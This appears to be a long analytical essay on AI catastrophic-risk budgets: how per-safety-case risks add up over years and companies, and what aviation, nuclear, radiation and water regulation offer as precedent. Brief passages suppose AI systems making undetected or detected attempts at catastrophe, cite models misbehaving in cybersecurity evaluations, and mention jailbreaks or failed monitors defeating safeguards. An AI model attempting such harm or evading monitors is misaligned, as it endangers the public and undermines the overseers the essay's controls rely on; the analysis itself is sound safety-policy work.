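The total risk can stay small indefinitely if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum stays below 2% no matter how many years are included. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) expresses this as a number of "years at risk". When the risk halves each year, surviving forever is about as likely as surviving two years at the original risk.

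The risk also has to fall fast enough to keep the total limited. If it were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it would shrink towards zero, but the sum of the yearly risks would have no upper limit. That sum would take about a million years to reach 14%, however, so the lack of a limit matters only over extremely long periods.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to existential risk (the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential) in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*. Ord notes that if the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Long-run safety therefore requires the risks of all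 future periods to add up to a bounded total. Ord calls this a "strict risk budget over our entire future", which successive generations have to share.

He gives two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever-greater effort. Some precautions, such as better institutions, keep protecting people in later centuries, and only a limited number of dangerous technologies may be left to invent. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is small enough and the future is finite. A yearly risk of one in 100 trillion would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

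Ord's argument is about humanity's whole future, but a government may be planning for thirty years. A constant yearly risk of about 0.03% adds up to 1% over that period, so the minister could meet that limit without the yearly risk declining. But the next thirty years would need a new limit, and if each generation allowed another 1%, the total risk would again approach certainty in the long run.

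Adding safeguards could reduce the risk over time, provided that they don't share a weakness. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on hard drives, adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has only a 50% chance of surviving a year, the data have a 29% chance of surviving forever, because all the drives become less and less likely to fail in the same year. But any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every drive reduces the data's chance of surviving forever to zero. The same would apply to AI companies that added a safeguard every year if one flaw could still defeat all the safeguards.

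A minimum risk of this kind is a realistic assumption for some software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that the failure probability of self-driving cars has a lower limit above zero, since failures of their safety software have already killed people. If AI systems also have a minimum risk per use, better engineering alone will not cap the sum of those risks.

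AI risk may also rise for some time before it falls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a hazard that changes from moment to moment. The hazards accumulate to a quantity *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

For the minister's scenario, *H* is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2, which again gives 18%. The paper's own baseline is far more pessimistic, assuming a 75% probability of catastrophe during a period of rapid AI progress without a pause, with three quarters of the hazard falling in the last three months. These figures are modelling choices that nobody has measured, but they show why an average risk per year can mislead when capability is rising quickly.

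Safety research has the opposite effect in this model. One year of it multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If all of the baseline hazard still lay ahead, that would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 39%, not counting the risk during that year.

Even modest trends in the risk per case matter over the minister's ten years. If the risk starts at 0.1% and rises by a quarter every year, the total is about 49%, compared with 18% if it stays constant. If it falls by a quarter every year, the total is about 7%. The trend will depend on whether safeguards improve faster than models become dangerous, and a limit of 0.1% per case doesn't determine which happens.

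### When one outcome changes the next risk

There is a version of the formula that does not require independence. Clymer and colleagues give it for two events: the chance of A or B is 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)], where P(A | not B) means the probability of A given that B has not happened. Extended to many safety cases in order, it becomes

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ),

where each *h* is the risk of that case given that no catastrophe has happened so far. If the cases are independent, every *h* is simply *p*. Otherwise, what happens in one window can raise or lower the risk that people should expect in the next.

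A window that passes without a catastrophe is evidence that the systems are safe. If the shared assumption is wrong, there is an 88% chance of a catastrophe among the first year's 20 cases. If that year passes without one, the chance that the assumption is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.12%, and so does the total risk for the remaining nine years. These estimates fall because people have learned that the systems were probably safe already, not because anyone has made them safer.

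This works quickly only when the possible error is large. The chance of 200 safe windows is 82% if the true risk per case is 0.1% and 98% if it is 0.01%, so such a record would do little to distinguish the two. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the risk is below 0.1%, the minister would need about 3,000 independent safe windows, which would take 150 years at 20 a year. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that when the requirement is extremely strict, other evidence would have to justify very strong confidence before road tests begin.

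Some methods try to use a record of safe operation without overstating what it proves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages to limit risk. As safe operation accumulates, cautious predictions about a limited future period become more favourable. A regulator could take a similar approach to AI, allowing longer periods of use or more users as the record grows. The predictions would still apply only to systems and conditions similar to those that produced the record.

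A near miss, by contrast, raises the estimate. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, where it had previously called it very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. No catastrophe had happened, but the incidents were a reason to raise *h* for the next case. They may also lead developers to make fixes, which would later lower *h* again. Sotos' model does not include near misses.

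How companies respond to a failed attempt can matter even more. In the earlier example, the developer withdrew all its systems after detecting one attempt, so the chance of a catastrophe was 5% no matter how many copies were running. Clymer and colleagues derive this result for systems that act on their own, without a malicious user.

Now suppose that systems at all five companies make such attempts, and that each company withdraws only its own systems. Each company has a 5% chance of failing to stop a catastrophe in time, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If a detection at any company instead led all five to withdraw their systems, the chance would be 5% again. A common response could therefore remove most of the extra risk from having five companies instead of one. It would work only if the companies shared their detections at once and the others acted on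 them, and a competitor might reasonably doubt that a rival's incident applied to its own models.

When a new model replaces an old one, the old model's risk from continued use ends, but a developer that keeps both in service runs both risks. Some of the evidence from the old model's safe record also applies to a successor that closely resembles it, though the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this evidence can be wrong. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's safe record should raise confidence in its safety under new conditions. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions raised that confidence only from 84% to 90%, and further scenarios would have added little.

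It is also unclear whether each release should count separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the hazard of running systems at a given capability from the hazard of moving to a higher one. The second hazard is proportional to how fast capability rises, so a slower rise carries less risk at any moment but lasts longer. Leaving aside the effect of safety research, the total risk from moving to a higher capability depends on how far capability rises, so it is the same for one large upgrade as for four small ones that reach the same level. Counting 0.1% per safety case would rate the four small upgrades as about four times as risky. Small steps may even be safer, because developers can notice problems between them. Clymer and colleagues recommend staged deployment partly for that reason.

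Finally, some catastrophes, such as the end of civilisation, can happen only once, so all that matters is the chance of at least one. Safety case thresholds usually refer to smaller events, such as thousands of deaths, after which companies could go on deploying systems. For these events, the minister would need the expected number of catastrophes and their severity as well as the 18%. She would probably not let the companies continue under the same rules after the first catastrophe, so the later safety cases in the scenario might never exist.

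## How do other industries connect the limit on one unit to the total?

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit the chance of a disaster per flight hour or per year of a reactor's operation. The expected number of disasters can grow when airlines fly more or utilities build more reactors, even if every aircraft and reactor meets its limit. Radiation protection and US water law set a limit on the total and require all the sources together to stay within it. Those totals are measurable amounts, a dose of radiation or a weight of pollutant, whereas the minister wants to limit a probability. None of the four schemes caps the probability of a catastrophe for society as a whole.

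| | Limit on one unit | Total | Link between them | If the number of units doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One kind of failure in one aircraft type, per flight hour | All catastrophic system failures in that type, per flight hour | Regulators divided the total by an assumed 100 kinds of failure | Twice as many flight hours allow twice as many accidents |
| Nuclear power | One reactor or one site, per year | No limit for all reactors together | None | Twice as many reactors allow twice as many accidents |
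| Radiation protection | One person's dose from one source | That person's yearly dose from all regulated sources | An authority checks that the doses fit within the limit | The person's limit stays the same |
| US water law | One source's discharge of a pollutant | The load that a body of water can take | The shares and a safety margin add up to the total | The total stays the same, so the shares must shrink |

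### One in a billion flight hours

A failure condition is a dangerous state of an aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, caused by one or more faults. Regulators call it catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In Europe and the United States, the limit for each catastrophic failure condition is about one occurrence per billion flight hours. The guidance accompanying *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the standards for large aeroplanes from the European aviation regulator, EASA, explains where this figure came from.

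Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures of the aircraft's own systems, such as its hydraulics or electronics, caused about 10% of these. Regulators thought that new designs should do no worse, which gave a target of one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

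(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

EASA acknowledges that the number 100 was arbitrary, but it gave each failure condition a fixed share of the target. Engineers could then assess the hydraulics, for example, without first analysing all the aircraft's other systems. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on the same subject, traces the method to Concorde in the 1960s. Without fixed shares, engineers had to analyse all the systems together to tell whether a design met the target, and British officials found that analysing every hazard this way was "onerous and somewhat impractical".

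The total depends as much on the guess that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions as on the accident record. If an aircraft had 300, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the target allows. The FAA can also accept a calculated probability up to about three times the limit. With 300 conditions at that level, the systems would cause about nine times as many accidents as the target allows.

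EASA defines the unit as the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur over the operating lives of all aircraft of one type, divided by their total flight hours. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring on any of them. The manufacturer could plausibly argue, as the FAA requires, that nobody should expect to see this failure in service. But with 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer about six disasters. The risks in the minister's safety cases add up in the same way.

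The limit also doesn't depend on how much people fly. If the world's airlines flew 50 million hours a year and every aircraft exactly met the target of one accident per ten million hours, system failures would cause five serious accidents a year, or ten if traffic doubled. To keep the number at five, regulators would have to halve the allowance for each failure condition to one in two billion hours. They haven't done this. The FAA still uses the values from the Concorde programme, because aircraft that follow its guidance have had an acceptable safety record, and it adds that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

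New kinds of aircraft also add to the total. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. Each would meet the same standard as an airliner, but their accidents would add to those of airliners.

Besides limiting probability, aviation rules require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure condition. EASA has a further rule for pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight, such as a backup pump that stops working without anyone noticing. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be no more than one in 1,000. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the chance of the catastrophe must still be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Without this rule, a designer could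 make up for an unreliable backup with a very reliable main system, and the aircraft would depend almost entirely on the main system.

The FAA also warns that failures may not be independent. Engineers have to look for causes that could make several systems fail at once, such as a fire, a bird strike, or a design or maintenance error repeated in each system. The manufacturer then reviews the system assessments together to check that the whole aircraft meets the requirements.

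### Reactors, sites and the world fleet

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal that accidents should damage a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. This goal is subsidiary to the commission's broader goals for public health. The commission told its staff to use the safety goals in a general way when writing regulations, not "to make specific licensing decisions". In 1997, its advisory committee suggested making the core damage figure a fundamental goal, but the commissioners rejected the idea, according to the transcript of a later NRC meeting.

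Damage to a reactor's core doesn't always harm the public. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The commission had proposed further study of a separate guideline, under which a large release of radioactive material should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years (NRC, 1998). The staff struggled to turn this into a workable rule.

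The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets some of its numerical targets for a whole site. Its Safety Assessment Principles give two levels for accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. The less strict level is one in 100,000 per year, and the stricter one, which modern plants should aim for, is one in ten million. A company can't get a larger allowance by building a second reactor on the same site, but it can by building at another site. Together, 100 sites at the less strict level would have a 0.1% chance per year of such an accident.

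The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If they all stood exactly at the US goal for core damage, there would be an average of

400 × 0.0001 = 0.04

core damage accidents per year, or one every 25 years. If the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about 70%. At the proposed guideline for large releases, the same 400 reactors would have one large release every 2,500 years on average. With 800 reactors, both intervals would be half as long. Many operators calculate a much lower risk for their own reactors, so these figures show what the goals would permit and are not forecasts.

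After the Fukushima disaster, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an American advocacy group, applied this reasoning to the United States. It argued that new reactors would not be significantly safer unless the NRC changed its regulations, so building more of them would raise the chance of a catastrophe. It criticized the rules partly for concentrating on accidents that reactors are meant to withstand and being much less strict about worse ones.

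The accident record gives a rough check on these estimates. By 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate, one per 3,000 reactor-years, is about three times the US goal. The comparison is loose, since there were only three accidents and US rules applied to just one of the plants. But Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, acknowledge that it is natural to ask, given this experience, whether the industry needs calculated risk estimates and how useful they are.

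### Fukushima as a test

Three of those five damaged cores were at one site, Fukushima Daiichi. In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, whose designers had assumed a maximum of less than six metres. The flood cut off power for cooling, and the cores of the three operating reactors melted. Hydrogen from the third reactor later exploded in the building of the fourth, which had no fuel in its core at the time.

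If three reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year and fail independently, all three will fail in the same year about once in a trillion years. Three reactors on the same stretch of coast don't fail independently, because one tsunami can damage them all. A limit per reactor can still give the right expected number of damaged cores if each estimate includes the risk from tsunamis. But it doesn't show that the damage may happen all at once, when the same emergency staff have to deal with every reactor. It also leaves out accidents that spread from one reactor to the next.

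The NRC has since calculated the risk for a whole site for the first time, in one of its studies. Analysts first look for anything the reactors share, then estimate how strongly each shared feature links their failures, and then calculate how often an accident would damage more than one core. Even a weak link makes such accidents much more likely. Suppose two reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. If their failures are independent, both cores will be damaged in the same year once in 100 million years. If a tenth of the accidents at one reactor also damage the other, this will happen once in 100,000 years, a thousand times as often.

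Analyzing the whole site would not have corrected the mistake about the tsunami's height, which affected the estimate for every reactor. Fukushima also showed that a site can be too small an area to consider. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the accident caused heavy contamination well beyond ten miles from the plant, the distance US authorities use for emergency planning.

### A person's dose from all sources

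Radiation protection has the closest precedent for giving each AI company a share below a common limit. Most national rules follow the advice of the ICRP, an independent body of specialists. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) recommends a limit on the total dose that one person receives from all regulated sources in planned situations. For members of the public, the limit is 1 millisievert a year (the sievert measures radiation by the harm it does to the body). The limit doesn't cover natural background radiation or medical treatment. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* explains that limiting a patient's dose might make treatment less effective and do more harm than good.

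A dose constraint is a ceiling on the radiation dose from one source, such as a nuclear plant, set below the overall dose limit. ICRPaedia's *Dose constraint* (2019) defines it as the level above which protection at that source is unlikely to be as good as it reasonably could be. Planners should reject any design that would exceed it. In the UK, the constraint for a new source is 0.3 millisieverts a year, less than a third of the public dose limit.

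Under Article 6 of the EU's directive on radiation safety, a public authority must make sure that the constraints are consistent with the limit on a person's total dose. If a family lives near three new sources, each at the UK constraint, each member receives at most 0.9 millisieverts a year, which is within the limit. A fourth source at the same level would raise that maximum to 1.2, which is over the limit. The authority would then have to refuse the fourth source or set stricter constraints, even though every operator had kept to its own constraint. It can do this only if it knows about all the sources that expose the same people.

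An operator is not entitled to use the whole amount that a constraint allows. The ICRP requires any activity that exposes people to radiation to do more good than harm, and it wants doses to be as low as reasonably achievable even when they are within the constraint. If a dose later proves to have exceeded the constraint, someone should investigate why, but the ICRP doesn't think the regulator should always act on this alone.

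Adding doses together makes sense because the ICRP assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, even when the dose is small. It estimates the risk of harm, mainly from cancer, at about 5% per sievert, so a dose of 1 millisievert adds a risk of about 0.005%. Two equal doses add twice as much risk as one, whichever companies they come from.

The limit on a person's total dose has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. It applies to each year separately, so someone who received the full public limit every year for 80 years would run an added risk of about 0.4%. It also doesn't cap the harm to a population. If a new plant exposed another million people to a dose within the limit, more people would be at risk even if nobody's total was too high. The ICRP wants operators to take the number of people into account when they reduce doses, but it advises against predicting cancer deaths by adding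 up trivial doses across many people.

The dose limit also covers only the radiation that people are certain to receive from planned operations. The ICRP treats accidents separately, as "potential exposures", and expects designers to estimate how likely they are and add suitable safeguards. A large AI catastrophe would be more like a reactor accident than the small amount of radiation a plant releases in normal use. So the arrangement of limits and constraints may be a good model for dividing a total among companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of estimating their risks.

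### A river's total maximum daily load

The US Clean Water Act requires states to identify waters that are still too polluted after the ordinary limits on discharges have taken effect. For each pollutant responsible, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load, which is the most that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard. Regulators divide this load as follows:

total load = shares of point sources + shares of diffuse sources + margin of safety + any reserve for growth.

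A point source is a place where pollution enters the water through a pipe or channel, such as a sewage works. Diffuse sources include fertiliser that rain washes off many fields, and their share of the total also has to cover natural background pollution. The reserve is optional, but the margin of safety is compulsory because regulators don't know exactly how a given load will affect the water.

Suppose a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might allow 30 kilograms for one sewage works, 20 for another, and 35 for farmland and natural sources, leaving 10 as a margin of safety and 5 in reserve. A new factory that needs to discharge 4 kilograms could use the reserve. Without one, the state would have to turn the factory away or reduce someone else's share. New polluters therefore don't automatically increase total pollution, whereas new reactors do increase total risk.

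The plan is weaker where the state can't control a source directly. Each sewage works needs a permit consistent with its share, but the Act doesn't require federal permits for ordinary farm runoff. If 60 kilograms come from farmland and natural sources instead of 35, and both sewage works discharge what their permits allow, the river will receive 110 kilograms, ten more than it can take. Federal rules let a state give point sources, such as sewage works, a larger share if it can rely on lower pollution from diffuse sources, such as farms. If the farms don't make the promised reduction, the river ends up more polluted than it would have been without the exchange.

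An AI regulator would have similar trouble with models whose weights are public. It could set a limit for the systems on a company's own servers, but thousands of people might run copies of a published model elsewhere. If the regulator divided the entire limit on total risk among the companies and reserved none for those copies, the total could exceed the limit even if every company stayed within its share.

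### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aviation regulators could derive their target from an accident rate because enough aircraft had already crashed to calculate one. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, and even a long record for today's systems might be little help in estimating the risk from more capable ones.

The aviation figures also cover only part of the danger. The FAA uses them for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the failure of a component with a known failure rate. It doesn't think engineers can yet put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or maintenance staff. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts strict control of the development process as a way to reduce design errors, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. EASA requires engineers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of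 these events excludes sabotage. Unforeseen behaviour and deliberate misuse probably account for most of the catastrophic risk from AI, so a regulator that copied the one-in-a-billion figure would be applying it to the kinds of danger that aviation handles by other means.

Aviation also differs in that it accepts some accidents. In the example of 50 million flight hours, the aviation target permits five serious accidents a year, and investigators can learn from each one. A government could likewise set a tolerable frequency for AI disasters from which society would recover. It could not do so for a catastrophe that ended civilisation, because there would be no later years over which to average. The limit for such an event would have to cover the whole period of exposure rather than start afresh every year.

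Regulators would also struggle to measure how much of a shared limit each AI company had used. An inspector can test the water from a sewage works and then the river, to find out whether the works has exceeded its share and whether the total is too high. An AI regulator could count systems, users and safety cases, but would have only an estimate of the risk, often from the company seeking approval. Nuclear power is the best comparison, because core damage frequencies also come largely from models. Even with decades of operating experience to draw on, the NRC does not use its safety goals to decide individual licences.

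### Features that could still carry over

Aviation regulators first chose a limit on total risk, then derived the limit for each failure condition from it. Their guess of 100 failure conditions was crude, but it is documented, so anyone can calculate the effect of an error. Clymer and colleagues' example of 0.1% per safety case has no such link to a total. Aviation regulators have not revised their limit as traffic has grown, but an AI regulator could write down how many safety cases it expects and revise its limit when that number changes.

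Water law shows that a regulator can divide a total despite incomplete knowledge by reserving a margin for uncertainty. It can also leave room for newcomers. For AI, the margin would probably have to be much larger than the ten kilograms in the river example, since risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It would also have to be in place from the start. States calculate a river's total load after finding that the water is too polluted, when cleanup may still be possible, but an irreversible catastrophe would leave no such opportunity.

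The separate ceilings in radiation protection work only because an authority can see all the sources that affect one person. Risk budgets for AI companies would need an authority with a similar overview. Experience at nuclear sites suggests that this authority should also look for systems that could fail together and assess them as a group. Two companies might, for example, use the same cloud provider or base their safeguards on the same untested assumption. An authority that examined each company separately could miss such links, as engineers did when they treated neighbouring reactors as independent.

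Aviation's ban on single failures may be the easiest rule to adapt, because it doesn't require a reliable estimate of probability. An evaluator could reject any safety case in which one jailbreak, one stolen password or one faulty monitor would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to add a second safeguard and show that the same fault could not defeat both.

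## How large should the total be, and how could it be divided among developers?

To derive AI limits from a total, as aviation regulators did, a regulator would first have to choose the total. Published figures range from one chance in ten million per decade to more than one in two, largely because they refer to very different harms. Nobody seems to have worked out how to divide such a total among AI developers, so the regulator would have to adapt a rule from another field.

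### Proposed ceilings

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gives the strictest figure. He thinks people would accept an extinction risk from AI of about one in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes this from his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

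In an interview that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell started from nuclear power instead. He said that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The nuclear figure is questionable. The US goal for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times higher, and Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's starting point as one in a million. One in ten million does match the UK's stricter target for accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 people or more. But extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths, and Russell's limit is only ten to a hundred times stricter. His limit is therefore lenient by the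 nuclear standard he uses, though no AI developer could currently show that they meet it.

Heads of AI companies have given much higher figures, but these are estimates of the danger, not limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither estimate comes with a time period, so they are hard to compare with a yearly limit. Russell says current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1% per year and would fit an estimate of 10% spread over a century. If the 10% referred to the next ten years, the systems would be one million to ten million times too dangerous.

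*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how a limit might be worded, as illustrations and not as recommendations. One is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other is a chance below 1% per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments on setting thresholds, but it gives no definitive likelihoods and draws no explicit red lines.

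Some AI safety researchers informally estimate that a safety case could probably get the risk down to 1–5% for very powerful systems whose inner workings nobody understands. This is a guess about what developers could achieve, and it has no stated time period. If the risk stays constant, the other figures convert to ten-year risks as follows.

| Proposal or example | Harm | What the limit covers | Limit as stated | Over ten years |
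|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's testimony | Human extinction | All AI | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 10 million |
| Buhl and colleagues | 1,000 or more deaths | One model | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in a million |
| Clymer and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | One system | 0.1% per deployment window | 3.9% with three-month windows |
| Campos and colleagues | $500 million in damage | One developer's model | 1% per year | 9.6% |
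| Campos and colleagues | Damage to critical infrastructure | A large language model | 10% per year | 65% |

One way to allow for the difference in severity is to multiply each probability by the number of deaths. *CENTRY* measures risk similarly, as the expected harm over a stated period. Russell's limit would allow about 80 expected deaths per year from all AI. If the event killed exactly 1,000 people, Buhl and colleagues' figure would allow 0.0001 expected deaths per year for one model, and Clymer and colleagues' example would allow about four per year for one system. By this measure, Russell's limit is no longer the strictest.

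Many people would object that extinction is worse than its death toll suggests because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, which is a reason to set a separate limit for it. Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The minister's limit of 1% over ten years could apply to catastrophes with thousands of deaths, but by Russell's standard it would be 100,000 times too high for extinction. If she divided Russell's limit equally among her 200 safety cases, each could carry an extinction risk of only one in two billion over the ten years.

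### Fixed limits and the cost of delay

Supporters of a fixed ceiling want governments to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone has a product to sell. Russell would require developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. Koessler and colleagues expect that choosing a threshold in advance would prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates.

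But a fixed ceiling doesn't account for what people would lose without the technology. Suppose a new generation of AI would save two million lives over ten years through better medicine, and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 2%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the break-even point is 0.025%.

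Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose waiting a year would cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%. This would save 500,000 lives on average, but about 200,000 people would die because the medical benefits arrived a year later. If a second year of waiting cut the risk only to 1.4%, it would save 100,000 lives on average and again lead to about 200,000 deaths. On these figures, the minister should wait one year and then accept a risk of 1.5%, which a fixed limit of 1% would forbid. In an emergency such as an imminent war, some people would accept an even higher risk.

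Weighing risks against benefits can favour stopping. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to estimate the total risk to society from an approach and to halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They suspect that an honest estimate would show the current risk to be unacceptable, whether or not the benefits are counted.

Companies can easily push up a limit that rises with the expected benefits, since each can claim that its product is urgently needed. Such a limit can also leave some people with much of the risk and little of the benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds can protect particular groups, and that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

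British nuclear regulation combines a fixed limit with a weighing of costs. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The minister could likewise refuse any plan that would take the total risk above 1%, whatever the benefits, and weigh costs and benefits only for plans that stay below that limit. This seems better than either method alone, because an optimistic forecast of the benefits could not raise the limit.

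### Limits based on poor estimates

A ceiling on total risk may seem pointless if nobody can tell whether the actual risk is 0.5% or 5%. When a lawyer asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage, he replied that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He did not know how other experts had arrived at their estimates.

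Collman and colleagues think developers should state a number anyway, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt a project. An AI company that names no limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders can't see how much. None of the five safety frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed stated an acceptable level of remaining risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer did not define the "severe harm" it promised not to tolerate.

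Raman and colleagues advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. If the minister thought that estimates might be too low by a factor of ten, she would have to limit the estimated total to 0.1% to keep the true total below 1%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. The margin could therefore matter more than whether the ceiling is 1% or 2%.

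Levy and Perl's certification scheme separates choosing a limit from testing whether a system meets it. They call the choice a normative act with consequences for civil liability. Because the limit is public, someone else can repeat the statistical test and confirm or overturn the certificate. This would make disputes easier to settle, but only for the random errors that their tests can measure.

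Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, in which risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set thresholds, because the thresholds depend on how much risk society is willing to accept. Campos and colleagues agree, and want regulators to use democratically legitimate processes. Until regulators set thresholds, they want each company to publish its own limit and consult the public about it.

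However, a limit that only informs decisions is hard to divide. If a company's share is one consideration among several, the minister cannot clearly say when the company has used it up. She could instead translate each share into conditions she can check. Campos and colleagues describe a relationship between the acceptable risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. In their fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and its developer must then reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. Under a smaller risk allowance, the developer would need stronger safeguards at the same score, or would have to stop at a lower score. If it could do neither, it would have to pause development.

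### From a 1% total to one safety case

Suppose the minister chooses a limit of 1% over ten years and divides it equally among her five companies. Each gets 0.2%, or 0.005% for each of its 40 safety cases.

This division works even if the systems tend to fail together, since correlation can't push the total risk above the sum of the shares. But every estimate has to be right, including its allowance for causes that affect several companies. Dangers that arise only when different companies' systems interact would also need a share, leaving less than 1% to divide among the companies.

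The minister would need to keep a ledger, deducting the estimated risk of each case she approved from the company's share. If the company withdrew the system after one month of a three-month window, she could return the part that covered the other two months. But she should not return the risk of a window that had ended safely, because the public had already been exposed to it. Otherwise, a company could use the same 0.2% over and over until a catastrophe happened. A good record might still lower the risk estimates for the company's later cases.

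She would also have to decide when companies could use their shares. If all five saved their full shares for the tenth year, the public would face the whole 1% in that year. The ten-year limit would still hold, but the risk would come when the systems were probably most capable. A yearly maximum for each company would prevent this.

### Risk budgets in existing proposals

Recent proposals for a "risk budget" divide risk within one organisation or one system. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. They then describe a developer taking on risk up to that tolerance as it improves different capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding, for example, might reserve a larger part of its budget for cyberattacks. If the tolerance were 1% and each of the five companies treated it as its own budget, the total could reach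 5%. The method would fit a common limit only if someone first gave each company a share of it.

*CENTRY* divides a risk budget only among the parts of a single AI system. Its software estimates the risk from each part based on the system's behavior, and can restrict a part that exceeds its allowance. It checks each allowance separately, so one part can exceed its allowance while the system as a whole stays below the total. The same would happen with companies if one used 0.25% and another only 0.1%. *CENTRY* does not explain how to choose the total or how to share it among developers. Its basic model can be extended with extra components, including one for interactions among several AI systems.

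Both methods could help a company to manage its 0.2%. They don't tell the minister why it should get 0.2% in the first place.

### Rules for dividing the total

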